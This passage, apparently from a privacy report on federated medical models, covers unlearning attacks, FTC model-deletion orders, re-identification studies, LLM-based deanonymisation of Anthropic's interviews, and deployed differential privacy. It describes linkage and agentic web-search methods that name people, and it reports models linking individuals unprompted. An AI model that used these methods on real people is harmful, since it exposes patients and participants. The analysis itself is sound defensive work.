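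Approximate unlearning changes the existing model instead. According to *DRAUN (2025)*, a common method adjusts the model to increase its error on the withdrawn record while keeping it close to the shared model. Hospital C needs the record to do this, so it has to keep using the patient's data for a while after the patient has asked it to stop.

*FedCARE (2026)* removed individual images from a federated model that classifies small photographs, and the result was nearly as accurate as a fully retrained model (82.21% on the remaining data, compared with 82.52%). A membership attack scored 50.38%, close to guessing. But that score is an average, and Knolle and colleagues found that averages near chance can hide patients who are almost fully exposed, so a hospital would need to run the attack on the data of the specific patient who withdrew.

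### Recovering what a model was meant to forget

Unlearning can also create a new leak. Anyone who has the model from both before and after unlearning can compare the two versions, which can help them infer what the hospitals removed. Comparing the two professors' counts of wealthy students exposed John's parents in the same way.

In *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning (2025)*, a server that follows the rules records how the parameters change during unlearning and uses the changes to reconstruct the forgotten data or their labels. The attack worked when the federation removed single samples, a whole participant or a whole category. In *DRAGD*, Ju, Fan and colleagues (2025) reconstructed forgotten images from the gradients before and after unlearning, and got better results on faces by adding public pictures. Some systems publish such differences as proof that unlearning took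 place, and *Verifiably Forgotten? (2025)* shows that an attacker can use that proof to reconstruct the data.

Recovering a label alone may harm a patient, because the label in a medical model is often the diagnosis. *Label Inference Attacks against Federated Unlearning (2025)* reports a 100% success rate at inferring labels when the federation removed a whole participant or category. The rate was lower when the federation removed individual samples that covered several labels. If a few heart failure patients left Hospital C together, the server might learn their diagnosis from their withdrawal.

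The attackers in these experiments mostly see what the server sees. The insurer could compare two published versions of the model, but if the hospitals had added new patients in between, the difference would reflect them as well. Exact retraining does not remove the problem, since the old and new models still differ partly because of the missing record. Processing many withdrawals together would hide each patient among the others but would delay their removal. Training both versions with differential privacy would also guarantee a limit on what the comparison reveals.

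If unlearning succeeds, the hospitals' next version of the model will no longer reflect the Hospital C patient's record, but the insurer's copy still will.

### Ordering a company to delete a model

Regulators can demand more than unlearning. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has ordered several companies to delete entire models. In 2019, according to Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms derived from information the company had collected from consumers.

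Everalbum, a photo app, had to delete the face recognition models it had developed with its users' photos, as well as the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that deleting the photos alone would have let the company keep what it had made from them. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, said the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception".

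Other orders followed:

- **WW International (2022).** The company, formerly Weight Watchers, ran a health app for children as young as eight. The government alleged that it had collected their data without parental consent, as *Akin Gump's FTC Orders Company to Delete Algorithms (2022)* describes, and the settlement required it to delete the algorithms it had made with the data.
- **Ring (2023).** Amazon's security camera company had to delete algorithms derived from customers' videos that it had reviewed unlawfully. CyberScoop counted five uses of the remedy by then.
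- **Rite Aid (2023).** The pharmacy chain had used face recognition on shoppers without proper safeguards. According to Mintz (2024), the proposed settlement covered the photos and videos and any models or algorithms derived from them "in whole or in part".

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may be moving away from data deletion as a remedy. At a conference in March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people regard such deletions as "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

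Even when the FTC orders a model deleted, large companies may not suffer much. LexBlog argues that they can collect new data through other channels and rebuild a model within days or weeks. The orders also respond to alleged wrongdoing, so they don't give a contributor who simply changes their mind a right to have a lawful model deleted.

Copies are harder to deal with. A settlement binds only the company that signed it, so a customer who had already bought the model could keep it unless the regulator took separate action. The phrase "in whole or in part" seems broad enough to cover a student model that the company distilled for itself, but a regulator would first have to trace that model to the original.

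Federation complicates this further because the shared model derives in part from every hospital's records. If only Hospital C had broken its promises, an order against C alone would leave the copies at A and B in use, while an order against all three would destroy a model that A's and B's patients had properly agreed to.

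## Studies that re-identified people in de-identified data

A record that an attacker recovers from a model update or a finished model may have no name on it, like a record in the de-identified files that hospitals and companies release for research. An attacker can sometimes find the name by **linkage**, which means matching facts in the record with the same facts in a source that names people, such as a voter list or a newspaper. Researchers have done this with insurance claims, film ratings, search histories and interviews. They disagree about how often it would work on carefully prepared health data, and much of their evidence predates language models that can search the web.

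### How a few facts single out one record

Suppose a town has 40,000 residents, and its hospital publishes last year's admissions without names. The local newspaper named a woman, born in 1961, who went to hospital after a road accident. About one resident in 1,000 was admitted after a road accident that year.

| What a newspaper reader knows | Residents who fit |
|---|---|
| She lives in the town | 40,000 |
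| She was born in 1961 | 500 |
| She is a woman | 250 |
| She went to hospital after a road accident | Her and, on average, 0.25 others |

None of these facts identifies her by itself, but there is a 78% chance that she is the only person who fits all of them. If the file covers every admission and only one record matches, the reader knows it is hers and can see what else it contains, such as a psychiatric diagnosis. If the file is only a sample, the matching record could belong to another woman, but a reader who assumed it was hers would be right about 89% of the time.

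A common defence is **k-anonymity**. *Explaining k-anonymity* (Rijo, 2026) describes a file as meeting this standard when every record shares its combination of indirectly identifying facts with at least k − 1 others. To reach k = 5, the hospital might replace the year of birth with the decade and "road accident" with "injury". At least five records would then fit the newspaper story, so the reader couldn't tell which was hers.

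This works badly for long histories. Suppose the file links each patient's visits over the years and gives the month of each. The month of a single visit divides the 250 women into 12 groups of about 21. Three visits in three different years allow 1,728 combinations, and if the months are random, about 87% of the women have a unique combination. After five visits, almost all of them do. To get back to groups of five, the hospital would have to delete most of the dates, which researchers often need to establish the order of events. IQVIA's pharmacy database had the same weakness, because a lasting code linked each patient's prescriptions.

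Location data are even more revealing. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in one mobile phone dataset.

### Insurance claims, film ratings and Medicare records

In the 1990s, the Group Insurance Commission in Massachusetts gave out a database of claims for 135,000 patients. It included each patient's date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney matched these with Cambridge's voter list, which cost $20, and found the record of the state's governor, William Weld.

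A voter list leaves out people who haven't registered, so another man with the same three details could have been the patient. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye later estimated a 58% chance that Weld was unique, in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (2019). By the same reasoning as in the town example, that gives a 77% chance that Sweeney had the right record. If the database had also listed the number of children, the chance would have been 99.8%.

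Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that people's tastes can identify them, just as demographics can. Netflix had published the film ratings of about half a million subscribers without their names, and they compared these ratings with public reviews on the film website IMDb. Their method gave more weight to matching opinions of obscure films than of popular ones. It allowed for small differences in scores and dates, and accepted the best match only if it was clearly better than the second best.

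Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, reran this method on samples of 1,000 Netflix subscribers, using deliberately inaccurate fragments of their rating histories. The method found the right subscriber 98% of the time with eight ratings and 56% of the time with two. They knew the correct answers because they had made the fragments themselves. Lermen and colleagues point out that in attacks on real data, researchers have had to rely on manual checks or guesswork to judge their matches.

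In 2016, the Australian Department of Health published de-identified medical records for 10% of the population. According to Rocher and colleagues, researchers re-identified records in the release six weeks later. They did so even though publishing only a sample of the population is meant to create doubt about any match.

### Estimates of uniqueness

The best-known figure from Rocher and colleagues is that 99.98% of Americans would be correctly re-identified in any dataset with 15 demographic attributes. They fitted a statistical model to census samples to estimate how many people share each combination of attributes, and did not identify anyone. The 99.98% is the model's estimate for residents of Massachusetts. Sweeney's often-quoted figure, that date of birth, sex and ZIP code single out 87% of the US population, also measures uniqueness. To name someone whose combination is unique, an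 attacker needs a source that lists the same attributes beside the person's name, and few sources list 15 attributes.

Some companies and statisticians argue that a released file is always incomplete, so nobody can be sure that a matching record belongs to a particular person, and that this doubt protects everyone. Rocher and colleagues set out specifically to answer that argument. They imagine an insurer that publishes records of 1,000 of its 100,000 customers. An employer finds a record that matches an employee, and the insurer replies that it might belong to another customer.

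That reply is weak if the record has enough detail. The model needed only a 1% sample of the population to estimate whether anyone else was likely to match the record. When it estimated a more than 95% chance that a person was unique, it was wrong about 5% of the time.

### The dispute over base rates

Critics reply that confirmed attacks on properly de-identified health data are very rare. In *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) found 14 published attacks that had re-identified people. On average, the attackers identified 26% of the records. The average for health data was 34%, but the studies were so few and small that the true figure could have been anywhere from 0% to 74%.

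Only two of the 14 datasets attacked had been de-identified to a recognised standard. El Emam and colleagues used the standard in HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which requires a custodian either to remove 18 kinds of identifier (the Safe Harbor method) or to have an expert certify that the risk of re-identification is very small. Only one of the two datasets contained health data, and the attack on it re-identified 0.013% of records, or about one in 7,700.

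El Emam and colleagues also argue that an attack hasn't succeeded until somebody verifies the match. Several records may fit the same person, dates of birth contain typing errors, and the attacker's outside information may be out of date. By this test, three matching facts weren't enough to confirm Sweeney's match.

El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) disclosed in *Correction* that El Emam, the lead author, had founded Privacy Analytics, a de-identification company. He therefore had a stake in the findings of their review of re-identification attacks, which is a reason to check its reasoning. However, the review's count of attacks is easy to check, and they cautiously concluded that the evidence was too thin to say whether de-identification works.

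Some later work supports the critics. *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* tested whether an attacker could match photographs to DNA records and found a low average risk. Even an attacker who knew a person's real physical traits, instead of guessing them from a photograph, usually failed to pick out the right genome. However, the software vendor IntuitionLabs cites a field study in which Sweeney correctly named 25% of the participants in a dataset that complied with Safe Harbor.

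Published cases don't show how often re-identification succeeds. They make the rate look higher because attackers rarely target well-protected data and journals have little interest in failed attacks, but they also make it look lower because people with bad motives don't publish their successes. El Emam and colleagues mention an anecdote about a banker who used loan applications to find borrowers in a cancer registry. A UK Biobank volunteer has since reportedly been re-identified, but nobody knows how many attempts there have been.

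Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The overall risk is the chance that somebody tries to identify a person, multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Rocher and colleagues estimate something close to the chance of success for an attacker who already has the facts, while the critics point to how rarely anyone tries and succeeds. A hospital could reasonably use the critics' figure to plan its security, but not to assure every patient that nobody can identify them, because a rate of one in 7,700 would still expose about 130 people in a million records.

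### What language models changed

The older attacks needed tables, so somebody had to reduce each person's data to a list of dates, places or ratings and then write a program to compare the lists. Free text was safer in practice because a person had to read it, think of possible sources and search them, all of which a language model with web access can do.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released 1,250 interviews about AI at work on 4 December 2025. Its software had conducted the interviews, and the company had redacted some details. The next day, the computer scientist Tianshi Li told the company that participants could be identified. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) reports an attempt to identify participants in the 125 interviews with scientists. Li used a language model to pick out the 24 interviews that mentioned published work and then search for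 that work online.

The model rated its confidence in the match "very high" for seven interviews. Li compared each transcript with the matched publication on methods, timelines and team make-up, and accepted six of the matches. Some of the publications were theses, which have a single author and so identify the participant. Others had several authors and only narrowed down who the participant could be.

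Three more groups then tried to re-identify people from the same interviews. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. Ko and colleagues also used the scientists' interviews, while Wen and Li (2026) used all 1,250 interviews in *AgentDoxx*.

| Study | Interviews | Matches accepted | How the researchers decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists | 6 | Read the transcript against the publication |
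| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists | 9 | Judged 11 proposed names by hand and rejected 2 |
| Ko and colleagues | Scientists | 6 | Required several clues and outside evidence to agree |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 | Required the same name in at least three of four runs |

The re-identification rate depends heavily on the denominator. Six matches are 25% of 24 but less than 5% of the 125 scientists. Wen and Li's rate across the whole dataset was 3.4%. Outsiders can't be sure that the matches are right, because Anthropic hasn't published the participants' names. Repeating a search filters out random errors, but a model could make the same mistake four times. A model's confidence isn't enough to confirm a match either. In 60 of the 124 confident answers from Wen and Li's first pass, the model had merely found Anthropic's dataset online.

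### Tests with known answers

To measure accuracy, Lermen and colleagues found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their profiles to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked a model with web search to identify each person. It identified 226 correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for most of the rest.

The study also included larger tests without web search, in which the attacker had to match profiles from two collections. **Recall** was the share of people the attack correctly matched, and **precision** was the share of its proposed matches that were correct. The best result was 68% recall at 90% precision, compared with near-zero recall at the same precision for the best method without a language model.

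The language models' advantage over the older method depended on the data. The older method was an adaptation of the Netflix attack, which was designed for ratings, so it was at a disadvantage with career histories. When both methods had to match Reddit users by their film reviews alone, the language models matched 2.8% of users at 99% precision and the older method matched none. Recall was also higher for users who had mentioned more films in both collections. At 90% precision, it was 3% for users with one such film and 48% for those with ten or more.

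People who link their forum account to LinkedIn are not trying hard to hide, so Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for more careful users. They argue that precision should fall less, because a well-calibrated attacker can decline to guess about such users.

The 2026 study by Ko and colleagues tested weaker clues. Given only two inaccurate film ratings, GPT-5 found the right Netflix subscriber 79% of the time, compared with 56% for the original method and 53% for Claude 4.5. The researchers then gave a Gemini model 40 search histories from a 2006 release by the internet company AOL, chosen for their repeated references to the same places, jobs or interests. It named ten people whose identities the researchers could corroborate from public sources. It also identified one person from 30 masked ChatGPT conversations, which came from the researchers' own group,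 so they could confirm the match. The researchers say that such cases show that linkage can happen but not how often.

Ko and colleagues also found that a model may identify someone without being asked. They gave models two small tables that had one person in common and an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 linked the person's two records in 70% to 80% of these tests, and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%. UK Biobank forbids researchers to attempt re-identification, but a researcher who uses an AI assistant could now break confidentiality unintentionally.

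### Whether masking names is enough

Wen and Li built a test set of 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves on Reddit and had public web pages. The five best models identified 47% to 48% of them. Identifications that the strongest models marked as confident were correct at least 89% of the time. Some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, identified 15% to 28% without searching, using information about the people learned in training.

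After standard software masked names and places in 143 interviews, at least one model still identified the person in 85% of them. The sample included only interviews where at least one model had identified the person before masking, so 85% is not the risk for an average interview. The result shows that a job, a project and a period of time can identify someone even after names are removed. Replacing true details with plausible false ones cut the models' average accuracy from 75% to 34%, but also made the interviews less useful for research.

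Instructing the model to protect privacy reduced accuracy further, to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where a model given this instruction named nobody, its searches had still found the person's name. An attacker would leave the instruction out.

The risk also varied with people's public profiles. The models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors, on average, but only 6% of actors. Most patients don't publish papers about the subject of their medical records, so the results for scientists and professors are weak evidence about a typical hospital file.

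Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, took 222,949 notes from a New York hospital, removed the identifiers that HIPAA lists, and trained a small language model to guess six facts, including the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance. They estimated that the best attack using those guesses would pick the right patient from a list for 0.34% of patients, about 37 times the best rate from always guessing the most common answer.

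That is still a low rate, and the attacker would need a complete list of the hospital's patients, which few outsiders have. But an attacker who knew a patient's hobby or had seen a social media post could do better than the six guesses allowed. By contrast, Maier (2026) reports in *The Text Beside the Image* that his own group made pseudonymised clinical text "very safe" by combining 15 programs that detect identifying details, though few hospitals are likely to run that many.

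*What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (2025) cites a review that found six publicised attacks on health data, none on clinical text. So the evidence on hospital notes consists of laboratory estimates, and the confirmed re-identifications come from other kinds of text.

### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic defended the release by telling Li that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts made public, and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". By 8 January 2026, the company had clarified the dataset's description but taken no other action, despite Li's proposals to withdraw the data and ask participants again. A spokesperson made the same argument in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’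 interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026), and added that the company follows rigorous de-identification procedures where a study calls for anonymity.

If participants understood the terms, this is a good answer to the charge of publishing without permission, but it is less convincing on anonymity. The interviewer told ordinary workers that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Anthropic can keep that promise by never attaching a name, but a participant could easily have taken it to mean that nobody else could attach one. Li notes that the company hasn't disclosed the full consent process.

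Under its terms for interviews since 23 March 2026, Anthropic may publish de-identified responses, in line with the choices participants make during the session. Wen and Li's results suggest that participants should not assume de-identified responses are anonymous.

### The same file and better tools

A custodian that promises anonymity can test the data only against the tools and public sources available at the time, and both keep improving after the release. On Wen and Li's sample of 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from April 2025, identified 42% of the people. On the same interviews, GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95%, though it is a stronger class of model as well as a newer one.

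New outside sources can have the same effect. The scientist in the seventh interview that Li examined probably had a paper still under review, so Li could not confirm the match. Somebody else may be able to confirm it once a journal publishes the paper.

The GDPR's test for anonymity takes the cost of identification into account. Li's attack cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes per interview, and Lermen and colleagues spent $1 to $4 per profile. A file that was anonymous when identification took an investigator several days might therefore become personal data without any change to its contents, and by then the custodian can't recall the copies.

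The promise that "your data will be anonymous" is therefore partly a prediction that future models won't be able to re-identify people. A hospital can more reliably promise what it controls, such as which details it will remove, who will have access, and how often it will repeat its tests. Those promises are less reassuring to patients, but the hospital can still keep them when a better model comes out.

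### What still leaves a federation

Nearly all the attacks on people's records required a copy of the records. Federated learning withholds that copy, which is an advantage over publishing a de-identified file. A secure data environment, a controlled platform where approved researchers analyse data that are not supposed to leave it, offers similar protection. The 2025 paper on clinical text found no published method for re-identifying people when a custodian blocks outside data and restricts access to legitimate researchers. One reason is that outsiders can't test such systems. The finding also doesn't cover the results that leave them.

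Small counts are the simplest problem. Suppose 12 of Hospital A's 100 patients had a stroke: six born in the 1940s, five in the 1950s and one in the 1960s. The hospital hides any count below five but publishes the total and the other two counts, so anyone can find the hidden count by subtracting 6 and 5 from 12. A colleague who knows that patient can then look for her in every other table with the same age groups, including the one on who stopped taking their medicine. To prevent this, the hospital would have to hide a second count or merge two age groups, and check each new table against those it has already released.

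Free text is harder to check because it has no list of columns to show what it might reveal. Error reports and comments on scans can leave a hospital during ordinary technical work. A language model fine-tuned on clinical notes can also reproduce passages from them, as the Yale experiment showed. If the hospital masked the names first, a reproduced passage would not contain them, but someone could still try to link the rest of the passage to a patient.

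Processed results are often safer than records, depending on their type. Jwa (2026), in *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, reports on a panel that rated 34 types of brain-imaging data, from research scans to maps and summary tables. The experts judged that 38% to 67% of the types could be shared with minimal restrictions, given suitable safeguards. These ratings are opinions about the likelihood of identification, not results of attacks. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* (2026) describes how to grade the risk for tables of medical data based on past attacks, preferably verified ones, but it does not cover images.

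A hospital can test its outputs in much the same way as its updates. Before sending out a table or a sample of text, it can check what someone with public sources could work out about its patients. It should run this check on its own machines, because sending patients' notes to an outside AI service, even to find out whether they are anonymous, could break the promise not to disclose them.

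## What deployed systems do

Google, Apple and the US Census Bureau have published privacy parameters for systems that take data from millions of people, with epsilons from just under 1 to about 17. These values are hard to compare because Apple's covers one report from one device, while the census figure covers a person's contribution to a national publication. Federations of hospitals and drug companies rely more on agreements between the partners, though some also use cryptography or noise.

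### Gboard's keyboard models

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, suggests words using small language models that users' phones help to train. Its early federated models had no meaningful formal privacy guarantee. The usual proofs assume that the server picks participants at random, but it can't do so because phones can train only when they are charging and on a suitable connection. Daly and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that the noise in those systems was too small to make up for this, so Google could only test what the models had memorised.

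*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2023) describes a training method that doesn't need random selection of phones. Its privacy guarantee depends on how often each phone contributes and how many rounds pass between its contributions. Each phone therefore waits for a fixed period after taking part, from two to six days across the reported models. Each round combines clipped updates from at least 6,500 phones, and the server adds noise.

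*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that by February 2024 Google had launched more than 30 on-device language models with differential privacy, with epsilons between 0.994 and 13.69 and a delta of one in 10 billion. Xu and Zhang call an epsilon of 10 "reasonable" and 1 "strong". "Reasonable" is generous, since a limit of 10 offers almost no reassurance by itself.

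The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on how many people use the keyboard in each language and country. In 2023 Google estimated that it could draw on 830,000 phones in Portugal and 16.6 million in Brazil. Each phone in Portugal could contribute up to eight times in 530 rounds, and the model for Portugal had the weakest guarantee, 13.69. Brazil's 2024 model had one of the strongest, 0.994. Google achieved this by using more than 12,000 phones per round and letting each contribute at most twice in 2,000 rounds.

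These guarantees apply to a single device rather than a person, and to a single training run of one model. Xu and colleagues don't count the privacy loss from trial runs used to choose settings, or from testing candidate models on users to pick the final version. Contributors also have to trust Google's server to add the noise. Only two of the 2023 next-word models, for English in the US and Spanish in Spain, also used secure aggregation, which made training noticeably slower.

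### Gboard's move to server enclaves

Google has since put a different system into production, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Phones no longer compute updates. Instead, they encrypt the training data and upload it to Google's servers. The servers process it inside enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor and its memory that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read.

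1. Google publishes the training program in a public log, with a policy listing the software that may process the data.
2. Each phone checks the log, encrypts its data and ties the upload to that policy.
3. A key service, which also runs in enclaves, gives the decryption key only to software on the list.
4. The program trains the model with noise and releases the result.

The keys expire after a set time, such as 30 days, although Google enforces this only on a "best-effort" basis.

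This is still federated learning under Google's 2024 definition, which concerns control over computations rather than where the data are. But a company that had promised users their data would never leave their phones would break that promise by adopting this system. The company could still promise that its staff cannot read the data, provided the enclaves work.

In return, users get a stronger guarantee, because the server has all the uploads before training starts and can spread their use evenly. One English model needed 5,000 rounds of 6,500 contributions each, 32.5 million in total. Google had 11.8 million uploads, so no phone had to contribute more than three times. Under the old system, a phone could contribute up to eight times in the same number of rounds, while many others never contributed. A Japanese model trained the old way used only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that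 were available at some point. The new system used all 17.8 million uploads it had collected for that language.

With fewer repeat contributions, the model needs less noise for the same privacy guarantee. Google tested an English model from the new system on 3.5 million phones, and people typed about as fast as with the existing model and corrected suggestions about as often. The new model's privacy loss was 0.215, about a third of the existing model's 0.641, on a scale called zCDP, which makes losses easy to add up. Epsilon falls by a smaller proportion, from at most about 8.3 to at most about 4.7 under the standard conversion with a delta of one in 10 billion.

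With the old system, a determined phone owner could inspect the software on the phone but not what Google's server did. Now anyone can read the server's program in the log and see how it adds noise. According to Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, which describes a related system, third parties could discover any subversion of its protections, as long as the enclaves work correctly.

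That condition may not always hold. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, write that researchers regularly find side-channel flaws in enclaves, which let an attacker infer secrets from signs such as timing or memory use. For statistics about Android's safety features, Google therefore combines enclaves with a new form of secure aggregation, so that no server handles an individual's unencrypted data even inside an enclave. Gboard's new training system doesn't have this second layer, since its enclaves decrypt each phone's data to train on it.

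The published policy also restricts purpose to some extent, because Google can't run a program on the uploads unless it was on the list when the phone sent them. However, the policy doesn't limit what Google does with the finished model, and the operator can supply settings at run time that never appear in the log.

### Apple's daily reports

Apple adds noise on the device, before it receives any data. When a phone reports an emoji, it encodes the emoji as a string of bits and randomly flips some of them. *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy* (Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula for this method, in which delta is zero. At Apple's epsilon of 4, each bit has about a 12% chance of flipping. Apple can't be sure what any one report originally contained, but the errors largely cancel out over millions of reports.

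Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview*, which dates from the time of iOS 11, gives these limits:

| What the device reports | Epsilon per report | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 4 | 1 |
| Typing suggestions | 4 | 2 |
| Websites that drain the battery | 4 | 2 |
| Types of health data the user edits | 2 | 1 |

Apple gives daily limits but no monthly or yearly total. It says that reports carry no identifier, that it doesn't store IP addresses and that it deletes the data within 18 months. Users can view the reports on their own devices and turn off the analytics setting that sends them. Apple's own policy governs how it uses the totals it computes from the reports.

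In 2025 Apple described newer uses of differential privacy without stating an epsilon. To improve email summaries, it sends devices numerical representations of made-up messages. A participating device compares them with a few of its owner's recent emails and sends back a noisy signal showing which made-up message was closest. Apple can then use the messages selected most often to generate data for training or testing its models.

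Apple says it doesn't train its foundation models on users' private data. Users' emails stay on their devices, but the topics and style of those emails influence the synthetic messages Apple may train on. Whether Apple has kept its promise depends on whether the promise covers only the emails or also anything learned from them.

### The census and the ban on noise

The US Census Bureau collects answers centrally and must by law keep them confidential and use them only for statistics. In the 2020 census, it added noise to many of the counts it published. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) gives the epsilon as 17.14, which applies to the population counts used to redraw electoral districts. The Bureau added no noise to the state population totals, according to Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026).

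Critics argue that the noise made the published counts wrong. Beecher Local's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026) quotes one who wrote that the government had taken real communities and "replaced them with statistical fiction". Alabama sued over the method in 2021, and a federal court dismissed the case. In September 2025 the conservative group America First Legal joined a new suit to stop the Bureau using differential privacy in 2030, according to Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census*.

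The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June 2026, then banned the method by prohibiting "noise infusion" in any statistics that the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes. The agencies must instead make figures less detailed, for instance by rounding them or grouping ages, and may withhold figures only as a last resort.

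Besides differential privacy, the ban covers synthetic data and record swapping, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). In record swapping, which the Bureau used in the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses, it exchanges the details of similar households. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, say that the order moves protection closer to the standards of 1980. The Bureau had already called those standards insufficient after it reconstructed and re-identified records in simulated attacks.

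Published 2020 figures are not affected. The Bureau plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to change the methods of the American Community Survey, its large annual survey, by 2029. In August 2026 it was still writing detailed guidelines and said many products would keep their release dates. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), published that same month, APDU, an association of people who use public data, blamed the order for an indefinite delay to the annual survey.

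The critics have a point that a count with random errors serves a town badly when it needs its exact population, while a rounded count at least has a known margin of error. But without noise, the Bureau has to check that nobody can work out a hidden figure by comparing tables. That is very difficult across a whole census, so the safe course is to publish less. Georgetown CCF cites a Bureau simulation for one set of employment statistics, in which the Bureau could release only 10% of its current figures without noise.

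The law requires the government to keep Americans' answers confidential but doesn't specify a method, so the government could drop differential privacy without asking the people who had filled in the forms. State governments had more control, because some of the Census Bureau's employment statistics use their unemployment insurance records under agreements that require noise. The Bureau will keep adding noise to those statistics until the agreements change.

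### VaultGemma's guarantee for a passage of text

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, without federation, on pooled web pages, code and scientific articles. It used differential privacy throughout training. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of about one in nine billion.

The privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. A long document can fill several sequences, and Google sampled some documents up to seven times, counting each copy separately. Adding up the epsilons for each copy gives a one-sequence document that appears seven times an epsilon of up to 14, and its delta grows too. Someone whose address appears on 50 web pages has an even weaker guarantee.

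Sinha and colleagues also tested whether the model had memorised training data. They prompted it with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or near-exact matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model they tested had produced some. This suggests the model leaks less than the guarantee allows, although the test looked for only one kind of leak.

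Privacy protections made VaultGemma much less capable. It scored 11 on a general-knowledge quiz, compared with 40 for a non-private Gemma model of the same size. Sinha and colleagues rated it roughly level with non-private models from about five years earlier. Google has released VaultGemma for anyone to download, and the privacy guarantee doesn't restrict what people use it for.

### Why the numbers don't compare

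The table shows what each published epsilon covers.

| System | Unit | Epsilon | What it covers | Who handles data before the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard, 2024 | One device | 0.994 to 13.69 | One training run of one model | Google's server |
| Gboard, 2026 | One device | About 4.7 (converted from zCDP) | One training run of one model | Programs in enclaves |
| Apple, emoji | One report | 4 | One day | Only the user's device |
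| US census, 2020 | One person | 17.14 | The counts for redistricting | The Census Bureau |
| VaultGemma | 1,024 tokens | 2 | The whole training run | Google |

Over 14 days, the worst-case epsilon for Apple's emoji reports is about 56 times that of Gboard's 2024 model for Brazil, although their headline epsilons, 4 and 0.994, differ only by a factor of about four. Gboard's figure covers a whole 14-day training run, while Apple's covers a single report. An iPhone can send 14 emoji reports in that time, so its total epsilon can reach 14 × 4 = 56.

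The two figures also describe protection against different observers. Apple's noise limits what Apple can learn from a report, because the phone adds it before sending the report. Gboard's noise limits what people can learn from the trained model, but not what Google's server could learn from the updates it receives. A user who is mainly worried about the company might reasonably prefer Apple's system for a single report, despite the larger epsilon. Apple's total of 56 is a theoretical maximum, and someone could exploit it only by knowing which 14 reports came from the same phone.

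Privacy losses also add up across models within one company. Google trained two kinds of model on phones in Portugal, one to suggest the next word and one to rank possible words during typing, with privacy losses of 1.86 and 0.99 on the zCDP scale. For a phone that contributed as often as possible to both, the total is 2.85. Xu and colleagues point out that each of their models has a smaller loss than the census, which they put at more than 2.6, but the combined loss is larger than that of the census.

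Developers sometimes make these comparisons to justify their choices. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* defends an epsilon of about 13.4 for a federated heart-risk model partly by citing Apple's 8 and the census's 17.14. But Apple's 8 matches two reports at 4 each, so it covers a single day, and neither Apple's system nor the census's trains a medical model. The paper's better argument is that the heart model did no better than guessing with an epsilon below 1. That explains why the developers wanted a higher epsilon, but it doesn't make 13.4 safe for patients.

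### Checks by outsiders

Outsiders have scrutinized Apple's system the most. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) found that the software strictly limited the privacy loss from each piece of data but allowed a daily loss above what researchers usually consider acceptable. The total loss over a device's lifetime might have had no limit.

Gadotti and colleagues simulated an attacker who collects many noisy reports from one person and tries to infer a general habit, such as which skin tone they usually pick for emoji or whether the news sites they visit lean left or right. With enough reports, the attack did much better than guessing. It worked best on people with strong, consistent habits, and in some cases the noise gave little more protection than sending the true data. Tests with emoji from real Twitter users confirmed that frequent users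 of skin-toned emoji were at risk.

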